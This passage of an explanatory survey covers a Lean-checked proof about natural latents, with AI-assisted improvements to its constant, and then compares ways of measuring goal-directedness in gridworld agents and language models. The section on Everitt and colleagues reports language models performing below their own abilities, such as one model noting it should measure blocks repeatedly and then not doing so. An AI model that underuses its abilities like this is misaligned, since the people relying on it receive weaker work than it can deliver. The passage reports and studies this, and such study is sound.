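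The results for bits also suggested a way to prove the claim. Stochastic errors were high where the simple bound on deterministic errors was high. If every stochastic latent's error were at least a fixed fraction of that bound, copying or the constant latent would always be good enough.

A commenter on Harwood and Gillen's post showed with a counterexample that this cannot work in general. Two strings of 2k random bits have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error. Copying a whole string has an error of k bits, because it includes k bits that cannot be determined from the other string. The constant latent also has an error of k bits, because it leaves out the shared half. The two-bit experiments could not have found this counterexample, because a single bit cannot be divided into a shared part and a private part.

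Harwood and Gillen had also tried to prove the claim by writing stochastic latents as random mixtures of deterministic ones. The standard inequality for mixtures gave an upper bound on the stochastic error, but they needed a lower bound, and attempts to reverse the inequality gave an unbounded ratio. They called their results moderately strong evidence for the claim and said they had no good leads on a general proof. They thought an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

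### The Lean proof

The repair took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of trying out ways to use language models for the work, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem says that there is a single constant C such that, for every pair of observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. This first proof gave C = 1771.

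Another researcher had tried the same thing with Anthropic's Claude Fable. After about two weeks, the model reported a similar result with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust it and asked for a formal version, but gave up after a week. The model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and it was unclear how much of the proof was valid. With a finished Lean proof, nobody has to judge the individual steps.

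Somebody still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would let someone write that false statement but would reject any attempted proof. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those 290 did not state the paper's main theorem.

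Lorell's theorem had an unusually good check, because another researcher had already formalised the conjecture independently, without using AI. A small amount of extra code was enough to derive that version from Lorell's. The researcher then ran the proof through a second checking tool, which is harder to fool than Lean's ordinary check. Other readers had asked language models whether the statement was right, and one worried that a model reading another model's code might make the same mistake, a problem the independent version avoids.

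A constant of 1771 is too large for much practical use. For two bits, copying or the constant latent always gives an error of at most half a bit, so the theorem with C = 1771 improves on that only if some stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.0003 bits. Contributors later reduced the constant to 698, with the help of Claude Fable, and then to 96, which raises the threshold to about 0.005 bits. A constant of 2 would raise it to a quarter of a bit. Another contributor, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of observables, whose constant depends on that number.

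Lorell expected the true constant to be about 1.838, which had kept appearing in numerical tests and was close to Harwood and Gillen's 1.818. A contributor who doubted the figure soon published a lower bound of 1.948, which showed that 1.838 was too low. A numerical search for the worst case underestimates the constant unless it finds the maximum. The error was much less serious than in the earlier search on resampling, because this time the claim was true and 1.838 still gave a reasonable idea of how far the constant might fall.

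### A stronger version that fails

Lorell's theorem adds the errors together, so a deterministic latent's lower redundancy errors can offset its higher mediation error. One contributor wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times as large. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, and the contributor agreed that it was correct.

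The counterexample uses the two fair bits that disagree with probability 0.1, and a stochastic latent that copies X₁ at random one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. The stochastic latent's mediation error is 0.526 bits, 99% of the constant latent's 0.531 bits, so the constant latent narrowly fails to qualify. The stochastic latent's redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits, while those of every deterministic latent except the constant one total at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much. If the stochastic latent copies X₁ one time in a million, the ratio rises to a million.

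The stochastic latent has this advantage because it can mix two deterministic latents in any proportion, which a deterministic latent cannot do. But the example depends on allowing no increase in mediation error. With even a small fixed allowance, the constant latent qualifies once copying is rare enough, and the ratio no longer grows without limit. The example also doesn't affect Lorell's theorem, because the copy latent's total error of 0.469 bits is lower than the stochastic latent's.

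Unlike the proof of the main theorem, this counterexample can be explained in a few lines. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose or try to explain where 1771 came from. When asked why such a simple claim had no common-sense proof, Lorell had no idea, and hoped that a simpler proof would provide some insight. The numerical work gave people good reason to keep looking for a proof and a rough idea of how small the constant might be, but it did not explain why the claim is true. One participant expected the explanation to come from a proof with a nearly optimal constant. If the true value is about 2, a proof that only establishes a constant of 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem.

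## Measuring goal-directedness in a small gridworld with maximum entropy

MacDermott and colleagues used a small gridworld to try out a definition, whereas the experiments on natural latents tested theorems. Their definition, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how well a goal explains a policy.

### How the definition works

Suppose the mouse in the row of three squares steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The experimenter first chooses a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

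A utility function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore form a family of model policies, one for each attainable expected utility, which in this example ranges from −1 to 1. Several policies can have the same expected utility. For example, a mouse averages 0.6 if it steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side the cheese is on, or if it always gets the cheese on its left and gets it 60% of the time on its right. MacDermott and colleagues pick the policy with the highest entropy, because this requires no assumptions about the mouse beyond how successful it is. At 0.6, that is the first policy, with an entropy of 0.50 nats compared with 0.34 for the second.

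The next task is to find the model that best predicts the mouse's observed behavior. Each model's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual step. The 0.8 model scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A model in which the mouse succeeds 90% of the time scores −0.54, and one in which it succeeds 60% of the time scores −0.59. A model in which the mouse always succeeds scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to steps that the mouse sometimes takes.

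Random guessing gives every step a probability of ½ and scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the best model's score minus this, or −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best model gives every step a probability of 1 and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69 nats.

In general, for an observed policy π and a utility function U,

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(a | s) − log (1/|A|) ) ]

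where m ranges over the model policies for U, the sum runs over all the decisions, and |A| is the number of available actions. The expectation is over the situations s and actions a that occur when the system follows π.

When the utility function is unknown, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the highest score of any utility function in a chosen class. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to test: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese, and one that is indifferent.

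### Calculating it over many steps

In a one-step world, a model policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. The model mouse steps towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy with an expected utility of 0.8, but 0.8 is its probability of success.)

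With many steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later. *Soft value iteration*, a method due to Brian Ziebart, handles this by starting at the last step, where the value Q of an action is just its expected utility, and working backwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The logarithm is a soft maximum, which for positive β equals the value of the best next action plus a bonus if other actions are nearly as good. The bonus disappears as β grows. The model policy assigns each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ).

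The last step is to find the β that maximizes the predictive score. The slope of the score with respect to β is the observed policy's expected utility minus the model's. So the algorithm raises β if the observed agent does better than the model, lowers it if the agent does worse, and repeats. The score has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. For the 0.8 mouse, the search can start at β = 0, where the model's expected utility is 0 and the slope is 0.6. It settles at β = log 2, where both expected utilities are 0.6. For the perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score approaches 0.69. It is 0.57 at β = 1 and 0.67 at β = 2.

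These formulas imply that, in an MDP with a given utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. The lopsided mouse therefore also scores 0.19, although its behaviour is more predictable than the 0.8 mouse's. MEG is in effect the entropy of random choice minus the entropy of the most random policy that does equally well, so success counts as evidence of a goal only to the extent that random behaviour would rarely achieve it.

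### Proved properties

Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change MEG. This is desirable because utilities have no natural unit. Ziebart's *maximum causal entropy*, the older method that MEG adapts, lacks this property when applied to a known utility function. It was designed for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent is optimising, and it has no separate β to adjust. With cheese worth +1 and no cheese −1, its predictive score for the perfect mouse is −0.13. Doubling both utilities improves the score to −0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed merely because the units have changed. For the 0.8 mouse, doubling them lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing. Under MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the model policy unchanged.

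MEG is never negative, because the uniformly random policy is always one of the models, so the best model can't do worse than random guessing. An early proof of this contained a mistake, but the result is true and the replacement proof is short. The upper limit is the sum of log |A| over all decisions. A policy reaches it if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A mouse that always steps away from the cheese scores 0.69, a value it approaches as β goes to minus infinity. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal and scores less.

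A system that can't affect the value of a utility function scores zero for goal-directedness toward it. All its policies have the same expected utility, so the only maximum entropy model of its behavior is the uniformly random policy, which predicts its actions no better than chance.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate steps. Suppose a mouse's moves today can influence whether it eats next week only through where it is tomorrow. Then its MEG with respect to tomorrow's location is at least as high as its MEG with respect to next week's meal. An observer can therefore find evidence of long-term goals without waiting to see the long-term outcome. The result applies only if the intermediate variables capture all of the influence. If the mouse's moves also affect next week's meal in another way, the best place to be tomorrow may vary with circumstances, and the mouse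 may not seem to care about any particular place.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues ran both versions of the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top-row squares between them are a cliff. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For unknown-utility MEG, the hypothetical utility functions were neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units that assigned a utility to each state.

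One experiment varied how well the agent played. With probability ε it moved at random, and otherwise it made the best move. The scores, in nats, were:

| ε | MEG for the environment reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
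| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise at the end of the middle column. MacDermott and colleagues expected this, and the definition almost guarantees it, so the experiment is a better test of the code than of the definition. No model can predict a policy better than the policy's own probabilities do, so a random policy has a low score for every utility function. At ε = 0.9, no utility function could score more than about 0.014 nats per move.

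The gap between the columns is more surprising, and the paper doesn't discuss it. An agent that makes the best move at least nine times in ten scores only 2.4 for the reward it pursues, while a fully optimal agent scored 37.8 in the other experiment. Since MEG depends only on expected utility here, a score of 2.4 implies that a policy not far from random could earn as much reward as this agent.

The other experiment varied how easy the goal was to reach. The agent always played optimally, but the goal region extended 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and down the last column.

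| Length of goal region | MEG for the environment reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MEG for the environment reward roughly halved as the goal got easier, though it rose again slightly at the largest size. Unknown-utility MEG stayed high throughout.

In a one-step example, an agent can move in four directions and always goes north. If only the northern square counts as success, the agent scores log 4 = 1.39 nats. If the eastern square counts too, half of all moves succeed and the score falls to 0.69. With three successful directions it is 0.29, and with four it is zero. An experimenter who is free to choose the utility function can always assign 1 to the northern square and 0 to the rest, which gives a score of 1.39 in every case.

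The CliffWorld agent behaved similarly, consistently heading for the nearest part of even the largest goal region. A utility function that values only those nearby squares is harder to satisfy, so satisfying it is stronger evidence of a goal. The utility function that best predicts an agent can therefore be narrower than the one it was built to optimise. This is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, but someone who used the result to infer the agent's intended goal would get the wrong answer.

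With a goal region of length 1, unknown-utility MEG was lower than MEG for the environment reward. Unknown-utility MEG is a maximum over a class that includes the environment reward, so its true value can't be lower than the score for that reward, and the search had probably missed the best utility function. An experimenter studying an unfamiliar system would not have the actual reward for comparison.

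### Limits and objections

MEG scores a policy on the situations that the policy leads to, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two mice would behave the same way everywhere except at the first fork. One enters a maze with cheese and skilfully tracks it down over a hundred moves. The other enters a sealed empty room, where nothing it does brings it closer to cheese. The second mouse can score at most 0.69 nats, all from its choice at the fork, though it would have done just as well as the first in the maze.

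One remedy is to change the environment and see whether the behaviour adapts. *Discovering agents*, an earlier paper by Kenton and colleagues, based its definition of an agent on this idea. However, its algorithm depends on the experimenter labelling certain variables as "mechanisms", and it finds an agent in the mouse example only with those labels. MacDermott and colleagues avoided the labels and left tests with altered environments for future work.

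They also note that the algorithm requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough, and that it may be too slow for environments with many dimensions. The score also depends heavily on the choice of target variables, so a low score may only mean that the experimenter didn't think of the right ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese. No policy gets any cheese, so wandering at random pursues it as well as any other policy. They accept that MEG is zero in this case, but point out that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This doesn't seem like a serious problem, because MEG is measured in nats of evidence, and a mouse that can't get cheese gives no evidence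 of wanting it. In another of their cases, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, MEG is again zero, because every policy has the same expected utility.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only to keep the cheese from another mouse. In a grid with one mouse and one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same steps and have the same MEG. An experimenter could tell some of them apart by adding a second piece of cheese or swapping the first for bread, but there is always a finer distinction that the grid doesn't test.

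They also add a second mouse that competes with the first, so each may choose its move by guessing what the other will do. MacDermott and colleagues model only one agent, in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Methods from game theory can represent two mice guessing each other's moves, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An experimenter who wanted only one mouse's score could treat the other's observed behaviour as part of the environment, though the score would hold only while that behaviour stayed the same.

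Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score describes how well someone's model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But two people who choose the same variables and class of utility functions will calculate the same score. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is enough to call the score objective.

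### Separating goals from ability

Many AI researchers want to know how goal-directed language models are. But a language model's actions are the text it produces, and MEG is uninformative about goals that concern a system's own actions. Later tests on language models have used other measures.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with performance. Everitt was one of the four people who defined MEG. The objection is fair for a known utility function in an MDP, because MEG then depends only on how well the policy performs.

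Two mice can both get the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. One always follows its nose, which points the right way only 80% of the time. The other has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way 20% of the time. If the experimenter records only the position of the cheese and the mouse's step, both mice score 0.19. The mouse with the poor nose would get the maximum score of 0.69 if the experimenter knew about its nose and modelled its step as a response to the smell. Nobody has such a description of a language model's limitations.

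Everitt and colleagues estimate the limitations by testing the model on parts of the task. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R_c is the best return possible with the agent's capabilities. The mouse with the poor nose scores 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the one that wanders off scores 0.6/1 = 0.6.

The test world contains three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In one task it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to report the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.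 The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while random actions and excerpts from Wikipedia interfered, and to do all this without being told the heights.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most performed below their own abilities on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o almost always built a requested configuration correctly when that was the whole task. When they also had to plan the configuration, they did no better than other models, which lowered their scores.

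The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and this ranking largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. That is some evidence for a stable trait, though all the tasks involved blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

The scores depend on the models using their abilities more fully on the small tasks than on the large ones. A model that underused its abilities equally on both would appear to have low ability and full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If a developer has trained a model to keep its answers short, the model could be pursuing that goal effectively when it stops measuring early.

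### Looking inside the system

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that uses a classifier instead of an explicit model of behaviour. They compare two procedures for producing a policy. For example, the first might pick a policy at random, while the second picks a reward function at random and solves for a nearly optimal policy. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. If both procedures are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule this ratio equals the odds that the policy came from the second, which a classifier can learn to estimate from examples.

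Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies that did so less often, and could reach more states, looked more goal-directed. For the language model Llama-2-7B, they instead compared copies that learned from every token in a set of mathematics problems with copies that learned from only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could still tell them apart after training on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the others. But this shows only that the classifier can detect how sparse the training signal was. They treat sparse training as analogous to a sparse reward, and have no independent evidence that it made the model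 more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried something similar with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activations instead of weights and because a different classifier might have succeeded.

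Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, returned to gridworlds and looked for the agent's beliefs, because an agent that is wrong about where the goal is can miss it while acting sensibly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate fully visible text grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It made an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

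An unneeded key could also draw the model off the optimal path. When a key was needed to open a door, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are useful.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to decode the model's map of a grid by reading the contents of each square from the model's activations. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but recorded the walls poorly. The researchers then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the model's mistakes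 came from a poor map. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. In mazes, where such ties are rarer, the figure was 37%.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information in the maps. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing a single layer at the positions where they had read the maps had no effect.

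## Telling agents from devices by comparing explanations of behaviour

MEG gives Dennett's lectern the highest possible score because it compares the goal of staying put only with random choice. A stricter test would compare that goal with a rule that involves no goal, such as "never move". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes such a test. It describes a system as a *device* by giving a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and as an *agent* by naming a function that the system optimises. Any physical system can be described either way, so the test is which description explains the behaviour better.

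The device description is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and the goal of reaching the ground doesn't. The agent description is better for the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. "It wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

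### How the comparison works

The observer starts with a set of device models and a set of agent models, and gives each model a prior. Let M_d be the probability that the device models give to the observed behaviour, averaged according to their priors, and let M_g be the same average for the agent models. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

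Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal, with a prior probability of 1/4. A model agent makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if several moves are equally good, and otherwise makes some other move. The observer considers every value of ε from 0 to 1 equally likely. If each of T moves is the only best move towards a given balloon, the run has probability 1/(T + 1) under that goal, averaged over ε.

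A model device reacts only to its own last move and to what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 contexts. In each context the device has some fixed probability of making each of the four moves, and the observer again starts with a uniform prior over those probabilities. If the triangle has made the same move on all n of its earlier visits to a context, the device mixture predicts that move again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 4). This is 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second and 2/3 on the sixth.

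### The verdicts on six paths

The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so the right verdict on each path is a matter of human judgement. The table gives −ln M for each mixture, in nats. A lower value means a better prediction, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in that mixture's favour by about 2.7.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
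| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing target midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these verdicts are clear. The odds are more than 900 to 1 that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon is an agent. The detour to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's path, because the balloon is hard to reach and few random or rule-bound paths would get there.

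For random moves, the probability of a device is 0.92, but this only means that the device mixture explains the moves better than the agent mixture does. Both explain them poorly, since guessing every move with equal probability would give a log loss of only 138.6 nats, lower than that of either mixture.

The path on which the triangle changed target was classified as an agent's only after Orseau and colleagues adjusted the agent mixture. With a fixed goal, the mixture had a loss of 92.1 nats, which would have made the triangle a device by a wide margin. They therefore let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and the loss fell to 30.3 nats. They had an independent reason for this adjustment, since earlier research had found that people often switch goals partway, but they gave the devices no matching ability to change rules.

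For this path they also tracked the probability of each goal. From the third step the triangle seemed to be heading for some balloon other than the magenta one, and this became clearer at the tenth, when it entered a corridor. The probabilities did not yet show which of the other balloons was its goal. The green balloon became the clear target only after the triangle had turned back and passed the entrance to the middle corridor, because the mixture can identify a goal only where the routes to different goals separate.

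The model agents also make mistakes equally often at every step, which is unrealistic. In the later gridworld tests by Arghal and colleagues, the language model's share of optimal moves fell roughly linearly as its distance from the goal rose to 20 steps, and was lower in grids with more obstacles. A model with a constant error rate would predict such an agent less well than one whose error rate varied, but the difference probably wouldn't change a clear verdict.

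### The lectern again

More strangely, the formulas can favour an agent even when the rule "keep going" predicts every move perfectly. Suppose that, on a path not among the six, the triangle is already moving right along a corridor, with one balloon at the far end and the other three behind it. The device mixture gives n more moves to the right a probability of 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)), and the agent mixture gives them at least 1/(4(n + 1)). The odds in favour of an agent are therefore at least (n + 2)(n + 3)/24, which is 1.25 to 1 after three moves, 6.5 to 1 after ten and 21 to 1 after twenty.

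This happens because the observer has to learn three unknown probabilities for the device's context but only one error rate for the agent. If the devices also had a single error rate, the odds would be almost exactly even. The same problem arises with the lectern. With five options per step and 25 possible goal squares, 20 steps of staying put favour the agent explanation by about 20 to 1. A comparison with devices corrects MEG's result only if the device models can express "never move" as simply as the agent models express "stay here".

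Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. If staying still is its only option, both mixtures predict its behaviour perfectly, so the probability that it is an agent stays at one half. This seems right, since its behaviour gives no evidence either way. The lectern differs from the stone only in that the experimenter has credited it with options it doesn't have.

Later measures have not generally kept the comparison with devices. Everitt and colleagues again use random actions as their baseline, so their score doesn't depend on whether a rule without a goal would predict the same actions.

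### If every behaviour fits some goal

An AI Impacts essay describes a creature that only twitches. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. If such functions count as goals, any behaviour can be explained as an agent's, so the comparison needs some other criterion for rejecting the agent explanation.

In the gridworld, the short list of goals blocks the objection. Running in circles doesn't help the triangle reach any of the four balloons, so the agent mixture predicts it badly. If the experimenter added a fifth utility function that rewarded each move around the circle, the agent mixture would give the 25 steps a probability of at least 1/5 × 1/26. Its log loss would then be at most 4.9 nats, far below the device's 18.0, and the method would classify the circling triangle as an agent. The experiments therefore don't test whether the method can withstand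 the objection.

Orseau and colleagues offer a more general answer: they give each model a prior of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest description. A utility function that rewards a particular sequence of twitches has to contain a description of the twitches, so it is about as long as the rule that produces them, and the prior doesn't favour the agent explanation. By contrast, the goal of winning at Go takes far fewer bits to describe than the weights of a network that plays it.

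But a device can be any program, including one that plans how to win at Go. Describing such a program takes more bits than describing the goal only by the length of the planner, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises long computations. This creates the opposite problem, because the penalty applies to planning by devices but not by agents, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. They did not try any of these priors in the gridworld, and the prior based on length alone is not computable.

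McGregor, who had worked on *Agents and Devices*, later helped to prove a stronger form of the objection. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system by a goal and the environment the system acts as if it believed it was in. Every system has at least a trivial description of this kind. Every deterministic system also has one that makes its behaviour the only optimal behaviour, in which the system acts as if it believed that any deviation would make success permanently impossible. Random behaviour is never the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do just as well. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

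McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for detecting agents by their behaviour, and cite *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it. The theorem shows that being optimal for some goal can't be the test, but a test could still be based on how simple or useful the goal is. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would learn much by attributing such a belief to a real agent. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect that limits on what an agent can compute or remember will provide a way to do so.

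Such limits can change what counts as optimal. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. The driver will always miss the right exit by following a rule of always turning off or never turning off. Turning off with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, so the best policy for this driver is to act randomly.

Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist of agency, penalises long goal descriptions in the score itself. As Xu and Rivera summarise the definition, the score for a given goal is the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does, minus the length of the description of the goal and its accompanying beliefs. The system's score is the highest it gets for any goal. The twitching creature therefore gets no credit for a goal whose description is as long as its own program.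 Like the prior based on length, this score is not computable.

### Counting the goals that fit

Xu and Rivera accept that every policy is optimal for some reward function and ask how many reward functions each policy is optimal for. Richard Ngo, who mentored their project, had concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah's objection was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Xu and Rivera score a policy by taking the probability that solving for a random reward function produces it, then dividing by the probability of picking it at random. In the simplest version, every transition gets an independent random reward between −1 and 1, and every deterministic policy is equally likely to be picked. A policy then scores above 1 if it is optimal for more than an equal share of reward functions.

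Counting doesn't help with the mouse that takes a single step, because its score depends on what the experimenter allows rewards to depend on, just as MEG depends on the choice of target variables. If each step in each situation has its own random reward, all four deterministic mice are optimal equally often, and all score 1. If rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mice that go to the cheese or away from it score 2, and the always-left and always-right mice score 0.

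The measure can separate policies without that help when actions have lasting consequences. Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. It values future rewards almost as much as present ones, so its best policy is to find the loop with the highest average reward and keep to it. Staying in A is the best loop for 17/48 of reward functions, staying in B for another 17/48, and shuttling between the rooms for the remaining 14/48. The scores are:

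| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Go to one particular room and stay there | 1.42 |
| Always change rooms | 1.17 |
| Always stay in the current room | 0 |

The mouse that always stays where it is behaves like the lectern. It rightly scores zero, because a mouse that wanted to be in A would leave B. This result depends on knowing what the mouse would do in both rooms, but *Agents and Devices* considers only a single observed path.

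The score for shuttling is less convincing, because shuttling between two rooms is equivalent to running in circles. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with simple rules, and running in circles follows a very simple rule. Xu and Rivera compare goals with policies drawn at random, so the device explanation gets no credit for simplicity. They describe this as a rough approximation to the device mixture, which they find more elegant. John Wentworth's definition of coherence also excludes shuttling. It assumes that all rewards lie in the distant future, so a mouse that leaves A for B must value B more, and one that then returns to A contradicts itself.

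### Sparse rewards and self-loops

Xu and Rivera also want to discount convoluted goals, and they treat a reward function as simple if it rewards only a few transitions. Sparse rewards should also favour policies that look several steps ahead. Suppose one of the four transitions in the two-room example has a positive reward and the rest have none. If that transition is a move between rooms, the mouse has to keep going back to collect the reward again. Two of the four transitions are moves between rooms, so shuttling is optimal in half of the cases and scores 2, while going to a particular room and staying there scores 1. Which policy looks more goal-directed therefore depends on how sparse the rewards are.

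Each of the 10,000 random MDPs in their main experiment allowed about a million policies, too many to score by counting reward functions, so they estimated the ratio with a classifier.

Every state had a self-loop, an action that left the system in that state. The policy's use of self-loops was the most useful clue, because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal policy stays only where the reward is worth having forever. The next most useful clues were the number of states within direct reach along the policy's path and then how long the policy took to enter a loop. Combining these clues raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

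When Xu and Rivera changed the task, their classifiers did worse and could not tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition. One likely reason is that the sparse rewards weren't very sparse. The program chose the number of rewarded transitions uniformly at random from 1 to the total, so on average about half of the transitions had rewards.

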